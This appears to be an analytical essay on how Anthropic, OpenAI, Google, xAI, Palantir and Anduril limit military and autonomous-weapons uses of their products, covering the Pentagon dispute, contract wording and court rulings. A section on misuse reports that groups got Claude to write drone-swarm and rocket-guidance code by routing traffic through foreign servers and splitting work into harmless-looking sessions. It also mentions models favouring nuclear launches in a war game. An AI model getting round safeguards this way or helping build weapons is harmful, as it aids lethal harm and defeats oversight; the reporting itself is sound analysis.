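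### Anthropic's refusal, for now

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive calls partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy" (Amodei, 2026). He writes that fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without any human in the loop, "may prove critical for our national defense". But he says Anthropic would not support them yet, because today's AI models are not reliable enough and the oversight such weapons need does not exist.

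Neither reason supports a permanent ban. Amodei offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, an offer the Pentagon had not accepted. But the statement doesn't specify what error rate or form of oversight would be good enough, so outsiders can't tell how close Anthropic is to changing its mind.

Amodei has also raised a concern that better models would not resolve. In a January 2026 essay, he called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This resembles the argument that a government whose weapons reliably follow orders needs fewer people to agree to a massacre. The February statement doesn't use that argument against autonomous weapons, so Anthropic could start supporting them without contradicting that statement.

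Anthropic's refusal does not cover software that recommends targets. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. The terms Anthropic offered would allow Claude to rank a hundred buildings as targets and an officer to approve each one in 20 seconds. The company's limit therefore depends on the same kind of human approval that critics of Lavender and Maven consider superficial.

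Older terms were apparently much stricter. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told Pirate Wires (2026) that they ran to 25 pages and barred using Claude to plan strikes. During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, those on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare".

It isn't clear which weapons the second restriction covers. If a ship's gun picks its own targets while a sailor watches with a stop button, humans are not "entirely" out of the loop, so the gun might count as only partially autonomous. A laser that burns drones over a base is autonomous but kills nobody, so the restriction might not cover it either.

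Enforcement was the weakest part of the restriction. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that it was "purely contractual". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the military used Claude. The version for national security customers scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores and the monitoring couldn't block anything. If a unit had used Claude to direct a swarm, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a contractor or press reports.

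### How OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept a limit

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The next day it published the agreement's main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), along with three "red lines". One is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

The contract's prohibition is narrower. The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but says it "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

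This condition gives the Pentagon a lot of discretion, because Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each target. If the Pentagon approved a swarm that hunts for tanks on its own, it could argue that no policy required human control of that swarm, so OpenAI's model could direct it. OpenAI could reply that "human control" includes the human judgement that the directive requires. Even under that reading, the condition would forbid only what Pentagon policy already forbids, though it would give OpenAI grounds to end the contract if the Pentagon broke the rule.

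OpenAI can therefore accept every lawful use and still announce a limit on autonomous weapons, because the limit in its contract excludes only uses that law or policy already rules out. Its limit on delivery is firmer. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, so they run in data centres and not on "edge devices" such as the computer inside a drone. A drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a data centre to choose a target, so the Pentagon can't use OpenAI's models for the weapons with the strongest military case for autonomy.

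OpenAI concludes that its agreement can't lead to fully autonomous weapons because they "would require edge deployment". That is too broad, because a model in a data centre could direct drones over a working data link without any part of it running on board. It could study their video, choose which trucks to attack and send each drone its target without anyone approving the choice.

OpenAI could also prevent this through its own safety filters, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and through its security-cleared engineers, who work alongside the military. Either might detect the drones over the valley and block the requests. But if the attack were lawful, the Pentagon could cite its right to use the models for "all lawful purposes", while OpenAI could cite the "full discretion" it says it keeps over its filters. The published clauses do not settle which claim would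 prevail.

The limit may also weaken if the Pentagon changes its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, conclude from the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent that OpenAI's claim appears to be incorrect. The contract's sentence on testing cites the January 2023 version of the directive, but its sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, which gives some reason to doubt the claim. This could matter soon, since President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June.

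On 2 March, OpenAI amended only the agreement's terms on surveillance, leaving the clause on autonomous weapons unchanged. The new text bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI permits target recommendation. Its contract requires a person to decide only where existing rules already require human approval, and ranking targets for an officer does not remove that approval. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that Maven's users now have newer versions of ChatGPT and prefer them to Claude.

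OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than Anthropic's had, and criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies. The criticism is fair on enforcement, because Anthropic could neither see nor block what the military did with Claude. But Anthropic's restriction covered autonomous weapons even where the law and Pentagon policy allowed them, and it is not clear that OpenAI's contract does.

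### Google and xAI

Google once had the broadest ban on weapons work. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* quotes a letter, signed by more than 3,000 Google employees, that opposed the company's work on Project Maven and called for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Google partly met this demand in 2018, when it left the project and published AI principles that ruled out weapons but allowed other military work. It removed the weapons pledge in February 2025.

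Google's pledge had no expiry date, but it lasted less than seven years. A company's leaders can rewrite its principles, so Google's ban gave no more lasting protection than Anthropic's openly temporary one.

By March 2026, Google and xAI had both agreed to the Pentagon's terms, according to Michael, whom SecurityWeek quotes. He said the same of OpenAI, whose contract has a clause on autonomous weapons, so Google and xAI may also have negotiated extra clauses. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had "never raised" the company's concerns. OpenAI agreed to its contract three days later, so Hegseth's remark is weak evidence about what Google and xAI asked for.

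The terms that the two companies accepted do not exclude target recommendation. Michael says Maven's users find xAI's model, Grok, much faster than ChatGPT or Claude. If xAI accepted "all lawful use" without adding restrictions, only the law and the Pentagon's own policies limit Grok's use.

### Companies whose products find and hit targets

Palantir sells the software that recommends targets, so it could hardly refuse that use. Polly Scully says each armed force chooses how far to automate within the law. This is close to "any lawful use", but Palantir presents the choice as a feature of the product.

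The drone maker Anduril also leaves much to its customers. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on an Altius attack, but this describes how people use the drone more than what it can do. Unless Anduril built the drone so that it can't attack without an operator, the customer's rules determine whether an operator must approve an attack.

| Company | What it refuses | How long the refusal lasts | Software that recommends targets | Who can enforce the limit |
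|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lethal autonomous warfare | Until models are reliable and oversight exists | Allowed | The military, since Anthropic can't see its use |
| OpenAI | Directing autonomous weapons where rules require human control; use on board a weapon | Disputed if the rules change | Allowed | OpenAI, through its filters and staff |
| Google and xAI | No unlawful use, by Michael's account | As long as the law does | Allowed | The Pentagon and the courts |
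| Palantir | No lawful level of automation, by Scully's account | Each customer decides | Its main military product | The customer |
| Anduril | An attack without an operator's decision, by its chief executive's 2023 account | Depends on the customer's rules | Not part of that account | The customer |

None of the listed companies refuses to help with a partly automated kill chain. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree with the Pentagon, or with each other, only about the last decision in the chain.

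### The exceptions that Michael says Anthropic offered

Before the dispute, the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier, even though the company's restrictions were in force throughout. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work that August and began to renegotiate its contracts. In the autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses".

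Michael says he tested Anthropic's terms with examples, including a laser guarding a sleeping base and a hypersonic missile. By his account, Anthropic offered an exception for each and told him to call whenever he needed another, and he answered that he could not foresee every case for "a three-million-person department". Anthropic has called this account "patently false", while Michael says 20 people in the room could confirm his version.

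Whoever is right, a phone call would be a poor way to authorise a missile defence. The two sides could have avoided the need for one by writing an exception into the contract for shooting down missiles and drones. This would have covered both the laser and the interceptor, and left Anthropic's refusal in place for weapons that target people. The Pentagon's own directive has a similar exception, which exempts supervised defences against equipment from senior review.

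A category limited to defence would not have given Michael everything he wanted. He said on a podcast that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomous weapons, because "someday it'll be real". The Pentagon was also pursuing more autonomy for swarms of armed drones and for underwater vehicles, many of which the category would have excluded.

The American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 made things worse. US forces carried it out with help from Palantir, whose software included Claude. Michael says that an Anthropic executive later asked Palantir how the military had used Claude, and that Anthropic implied it might withdraw the software or add a block. Anthropic denies this and says it discussed only routine technical matters with its partners.

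A supplier that can't see how a customer uses its product has few ways besides asking to check that the customer is following the contract. Michael considered Anthropic's question an attempt to get classified information, and later cited the episode as a reason to distrust the company. So Anthropic could not have enforced its restriction by asking questions without risking the contract.

### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

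On 9 January, Hegseth's AI memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Amodei and Michael continued to exchange draft wording by email. In one message, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats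 contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even if unrelated to the military. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Hegseth's announcement and told Anthropic "we are very close here".

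Supporters of the government's position object to a company having any say in military operations. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a supplier can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". When an appeals court temporarily let the designation stand in April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

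Anthropic would have had a veto over the raid in Venezuela if it could have switched Claude off during the operation. A restriction that the Pentagon reads before signing is more like a limited product, which the Pentagon can decline to buy. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. But the Pentagon could not easily decline, because it had only Claude for much of its classified work. Michael has since said that relying on one model was a mistake.

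### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The federal court in northern California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, which relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after delivery. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and it cited the company's criticism in the press as evidence. The court held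 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the procurement law it relied on. It also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. It was applying a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority reasoned roughly as follows:

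1. The law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function.
2. The person's motive doesn't matter, so Anthropic's "noble intentions" are no defence.
3. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version.
4. The Pentagon needs new versions, because it can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".
5. So the Pentagon could reasonably treat Claude as a supply chain risk.

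The third step is a reply to Anthropic's point that it had no remote "kill switch". A company doesn't need one if it can train the next version to refuse certain tasks. But every developer trains its next version, so the argument also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI. It applies even more strongly to OpenAI, because OpenAI says it runs and updates filters on the military's system, and a filter can block a request without retraining. Anthropic differed from the others in having refused a contract term. The majority rejected the retaliation claim on the same ground, holding that the Pentagon had excluded the company for that refusal and not for its views on AI regulation.

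Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", and she concluded that "manipulate" covers only deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI would face that choice if it ever blocked a lawful request to direct a swarm.

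Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. Neither court decided whether an autonomous weapon would be lawful, or whether Claude is reliable enough to be used in one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

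Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. On 6 March it ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, including all of Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The delay suggests that Claude was hard to remove, but the Pentagon found other suppliers. One company's refusal can slow an armed force down and deprive it of a good model, but the armed force can still buy a similar model with fewer conditions.

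### Attack drone code written with Claude

Anthropic can see much more of what its ordinary customers do than it could of what the Pentagon did, and its usage policy forbids those customers from designing any weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how some of them did so anyway, including a small group in Russia, probably freelancers, who used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones.

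The group began in mid-May 2026. Claude's coding tool wrote and tested the programs and saved them in the group's own files. The programs included shared memory for the swarm, camera guidance to steer a drone to its target, and a tool for locating enemy drone pilots by their radio links. A small language model on each drone was to decide whether to attack, observe or return. The developers also trained an image-recognition program on footage of the war in Ukraine to classify targets as "enemy" or "friendly".

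The group designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and detonate with no human in the loop. This would have fully automated a single engagement, the use that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon. The group tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with it. The group claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and other sources, but Anthropic could not verify this.

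Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, but the group got around the block by routing its traffic through rented servers abroad. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. Anthropic found the weapons work through an internal investigation and banned the accounts by the end of August, so the group may have had access for up to three and a half months.

The account comes from Anthropic alone, and the company benefits from looking vigilant. But it also describes failures, including another case in which a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but others got through because the group hid its purpose and split the work into sessions that each looked harmless. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to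 find out why.

The report also describes target recommendation software. A researcher in China used Claude to build about 16 modules that rank radars, missile sites and command posts by value and assign aircraft to jam them. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Anthropic banned the accounts but was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for similar work, so its rules on such software depend on the customer.

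These cases also show a gap in the promises to the Pentagon. OpenAI's contract bars its model from directing certain weapons, and its cloud-only rule keeps the model from running on the drone. Neither clearly bars the model from writing the software that a drone will run. The Russian group used Claude only through the cloud, and a different, smaller model on board the drone was to pick the targets.

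The risk is growing as models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier models "just wouldn't be as good" at optimising a drone or the software on a missile, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic has since added classifiers meant to block more weapons work. The classifiers can block new requests, but the Russian group already had its code on its own machines, and banning its accounts could not remove it.

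## Whether it is true that no one seeks full automation

Some officials and companies openly want or sell weapons that select their own targets, so it is false that no one seeks to automate single engagements. The claim holds up fairly well for the whole process of starting and running a war. Officials who defend military AI often say that machines will speed up the kill chain while people keep the decision to use force. The strongest version of their claim is that no responsible government or company wants a machine to decide by itself to kill, and that the automatic weapons already in service are narrow defences that people choose to switch on.

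### Who makes the claim

Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made one of the broadest promises in January 2025. "We'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force," Plumb said in an interview quoted by Futurism, citing reliability and ethics. Plumb also said that the Pentagon does not buy or operate fully autonomous weapons. According to Slashdot's *The Pentagon Says AI is Speeding Up Its 'Kill Chain'*, Plumb said in the same interview that AI was speeding up the kill chain and gave the Pentagon a "significant advantage" in identifying, tracking and assessing threats.

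The next administration made a similar denial. On 26 February 2026, during the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the military did not want "to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando's *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands*). This wording allows any autonomous weapon that involves a human at some point. Some news reports shortened it to a lack of interest in autonomous weapons, which would be a much broader denial.

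The Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's restriction doesn't show that it was insincere when it denied wanting such weapons. If the denial was true, the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting, but Parnell's stated reason for refusing was that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions.

David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling the kill chain". He told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The distinction is clear for a program that sorts satellite images, which supports the chain, and for one that picks a country to attack, which controls it. A munition searching a valley for launchers is harder to place, because a commander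 controls where it searches and the software controls what it hits. Directive 3000.09 sets the same standard as Deptula, and such a munition can meet it. His distinction therefore doesn't rule out full automation of a single engagement.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir have not permanently ruled out full automation. Anthropic says its refusal is temporary. OpenAI's contract forbids its models from directing autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control, and Palantir lets its customers choose the level of automation.

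These people speak for their own organisations. None of them says that no one seeks full automation, and US officials often add that America's rivals want it.

### Deciding whether to go to war

Parnell, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Palantir's Polly Scully disagree about a great deal, but none of them has asked for a machine that decides whether, where and against whom to fight. Political leaders have a selfish reason not to want one, since it would take away their power, but a commander gives up much less power by launching a drone that chooses which truck to attack.

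Governments have been most specific about nuclear weapons. France, the UK, China and the United States have all said they would require a human in decisions to use them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*. A senior US defence official told the Washington Post in February 2026 that this was still Pentagon policy and there was "no policy under consideration" to hand the decision to AI.

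These promises may have required little change. When Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not come from any worry that either country was about to give that control to AI (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). If Sullivan was right, both leaders promised not to do something that neither had planned, which still supports the claim that neither government was seeking this form of full automation.

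Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons. He said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). "SI" is short for superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. A bombing campaign is surely a major military action, but a drone's attack on one truck probably isn't. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

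Public statements can't prove that no government or officer wants to automate the whole process. The most likely exception is automatic retaliation. A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders might want a system that would strike back without them, and it might build one in secret.

The whole process could also become more automated without anyone seeking it. When King's College London held a nuclear war game for language models, many of the best-known models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, soon favoured launching warheads. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, told the Post that having a human in the loop is not enough if AI shapes what that human decides. A president who followed such a model's advice within a few minutes would not break any promise about human control, even though the model had shaped the decision.

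### What the Pentagon is asking for

A little over a week after Parnell's denial, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said on a podcast that he needed an AI company to be a "reliable, steady partner" in work on autonomy. He said the military was developing procedures for different levels of autonomy according to the risk (SecurityWeek).

According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, Michael told a Senate subcommittee on 19 May that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries can do and partly because of lessons from the war in Iran. He wanted autonomous systems to look for mines in the Strait of Hormuz. He also described an interceptor in space that could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it releases decoys. He complained that Anthropic's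 terms had ruled out uses the Pentagon wanted to pursue, including "directing interceptions" and "developing weapons systems".

If the interceptor fires without anyone approving its target, as Michael has suggested it should, he is openly seeking full automation of a single engagement. The same is true of the laser he wants for shooting down drones over a base while people there sleep. Both uses are easy to justify because the targets are objects. But the Pentagon also wants more autonomy for swarms of armed drones, and grading autonomy by risk doesn't by itself forbid an autonomous attack on people. Such an attack would presumably fall into a higher risk category, and the Pentagon would decide what that category allows.

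The Pentagon's 2027 budget request suggests that it seeks full automation, though the request may not settle the matter. It includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, more than 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group grew out of Replicator, a programme the Pentagon announced in 2023 to field large numbers of cheap drones to counter China. Replicator had stalled by 2025, according to Defense One (2026).

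The increase is less dramatic than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" oversight of all uncrewed systems and put the total at $53.6 billion, including operations, training and maintenance. If some of that money previously came from other budgets, spending on drones has grown by much less than 240 times. It was also only a request, and the administration's whole defence budget of $1.5 trillion depended on Congress approving $350 billion of it outside the yearly spending bills, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

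*Pentagon wants $54B for drones, more than most nations' military budgets* reports that part of the money would pay to train people to operate drones. The Pentagon also plans new career fields in robotics for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent). Announcing the command, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for career paths for people he described as "a new generation of autonomous warfighters" (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An armed force that expected drones to do everything would need less of this training, though it would still need people to launch and repair the drones.

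The spending is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants a huge number of uncrewed weapons, but weak evidence about whether people or software will choose their targets. Using many drones at once does create some pressure towards autonomy, because one pilot can fly single-use drones one after another, but flying 100 at once takes either 100 pilots or software that does much of their work.

According to The Cipher Brief, Sen. Joni Ernst, who chaired the May hearing, said the Pentagon was linking AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than Directive 3000.09 envisioned. This is a better reason for concern than the size of the budget, though she did not say whether a person would still approve each target.

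Some soldiers also believe that the military is moving this way. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes a "growing desire" to remove the human from lethal decisions. In 2009 Ramos led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to show where the enemy was, so Ramos authorised fire. It hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks AI might have flagged the contradictions but opposes letting it make the decision. He names no official who wants that, so the article is better evidence that some soldiers worry about full automation than that anyone plans it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them.

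### Four meanings of "human involvement"

Whether Michael's plans contradict the denials depends on what counts as human involvement. A person might approve each target, monitor the weapon and be able to stop it, launch or activate it, or only write the rules it follows.

| What the person does | Plumb: humans are always involved in the decision to use force | Parnell: the Pentagon doesn't want weapons without human involvement |
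|---|---|---|
| Approves each target | False, since Phalanx and Patriot can fire without approval | Conflicts with Michael's laser and interceptor |
| Watches and can stop the attack | True of Phalanx and Patriot, false of landmines | Conflicts with the laser if everyone is asleep |
| Launches the weapon or switches it on | True of all these weapons | Fits everything Michael has described |
| Writes the rules | True of any weapon | Excludes nothing |

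Plumb and Parnell probably meant something close to the third row. The Pentagon's directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, and Plumb must have known about Phalanx, which the Navy has used for decades. Many people who hear that humans will always be involved probably imagine the first row, where an officer looks at a picture and approves the target.

Launching a weapon is a weak form of human involvement. People also launched the ten quadcopters that were reportedly sent to hunt soldiers near Bakhmut, so if launching counts as involvement, Parnell's denial would allow the Pentagon to build the same thing. Writing the rules is a weaker form still. If that counts, a human would be involved even when a machine started a war under rules someone wrote ten years earlier, and the denial would not rule out even full automation of the whole process.

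Adm. Brad Cooper of Central Command promised that humans will always have the final say on what to shoot. This is more demanding, because it can only mean that humans approve targets. It can't be true of a ship's gun in automatic mode, but it could be true of planned strikes such as those on Iran, which Cooper probably had in mind. Bessent's statement is much harder to break because it covers only major military action, so a government could automate any number of small attacks without violating it.

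An official could make a denial clear by saying whether a weapon may attack a target that no person has approved and, if so, which kinds of target.

### What the makers say

Some arms companies openly advertise full autonomy. Israel Aerospace Industries, for example, markets its radar-hunting Harpy as "fully autonomous", which refutes the claim that no one seeks to fully automate an individual engagement. Its customers presumably want that capability too.

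Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the US weapons company Anduril, has written that the Pentagon has bought and used autonomous weapons for decades, and gave a ship's automatic gun as an example. Plumb said the Pentagon buys no weapons without a human in the loop. They may agree on the facts, since the gun can pick its own targets but a crew decides when to turn it on.

In marketing quoted by Just Security, Anduril promises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". If the team is small, this can be consistent with its chief executive's account of an operator deciding on each Altius attack. But if 20 drones each found a target in the same minute, the operator would have three seconds to decide on each attack.

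Other weapons makers insist that a human is involved. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, says an operator fully carries out its precision strikes, and disputes that the drone acted autonomously in Libya. Companies have commercial reasons to say this, because a reputation for uncontrolled killing could put off buyers or attract regulation.

Ukraine seems to want the option of fully automating some engagements, though people still choose the targets for most of its drones. Its former defence minister says it is testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, the drones could identify and rank targets and keep flying after losing their radio link, but Just Security reports that operators selected the final target groups on their screens. The drone maker who disclosed the Bakhmut test is also keeping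 a human at the last step of his next project.

### Whether America's rivals seek it

Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general and former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, which works on future weapons, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are aiming to replace humans with AI. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. "That's what our adversaries are developing," he said. Coffman may have seen classified intelligence that supports this, but the article cites no programme, test or document.

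His example describes a single engagement. A gun that shoots at anything that moves has much in common with a landmine, which the US military has long used, and it is not evidence of whether a government wants a machine to decide on war. The evidence also varies widely between the four countries.

Russia is very likely seeking full automation of some engagements. There is good evidence for this from recovered drones that had no link to an operator, one of which contained target-recognition code. It would still be an exaggeration to say that Russia is replacing humans, because operators pick the targets of most of its Molniya drones.

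The public case that China seeks full automation is mostly inference. Breaking Defense points out that China defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that it can claim to support a ban that would not cover most of the systems an armed force might build. China also abstained on a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that passed by 164 votes to five. A government that wanted to keep its options open would do the same whether or not it had a programme. SecurityWeek reports Michael saying on the podcast only that rivals like China "could" give their machines more autonomy. On nuclear weapons, China has made the same promise as the United States.

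Coffman's word is the only evidence for his claim about North Korea and Iran. Both countries have a plausible motive, because an enemy with better jammers could cut the links to their drones. But almost every country that might fight a stronger one has the same motive, and as far as anyone has shown, most of them have not built such weapons.

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military AI similarly accused unnamed competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and offered no examples (White House). Both statements came from people arguing about how the United States should use AI, and a belief that rivals have no scruples makes it easier to argue for faster adoption at home. Chinese or Russian officials could likewise quote Michael to argue for faster adoption in their own countries.
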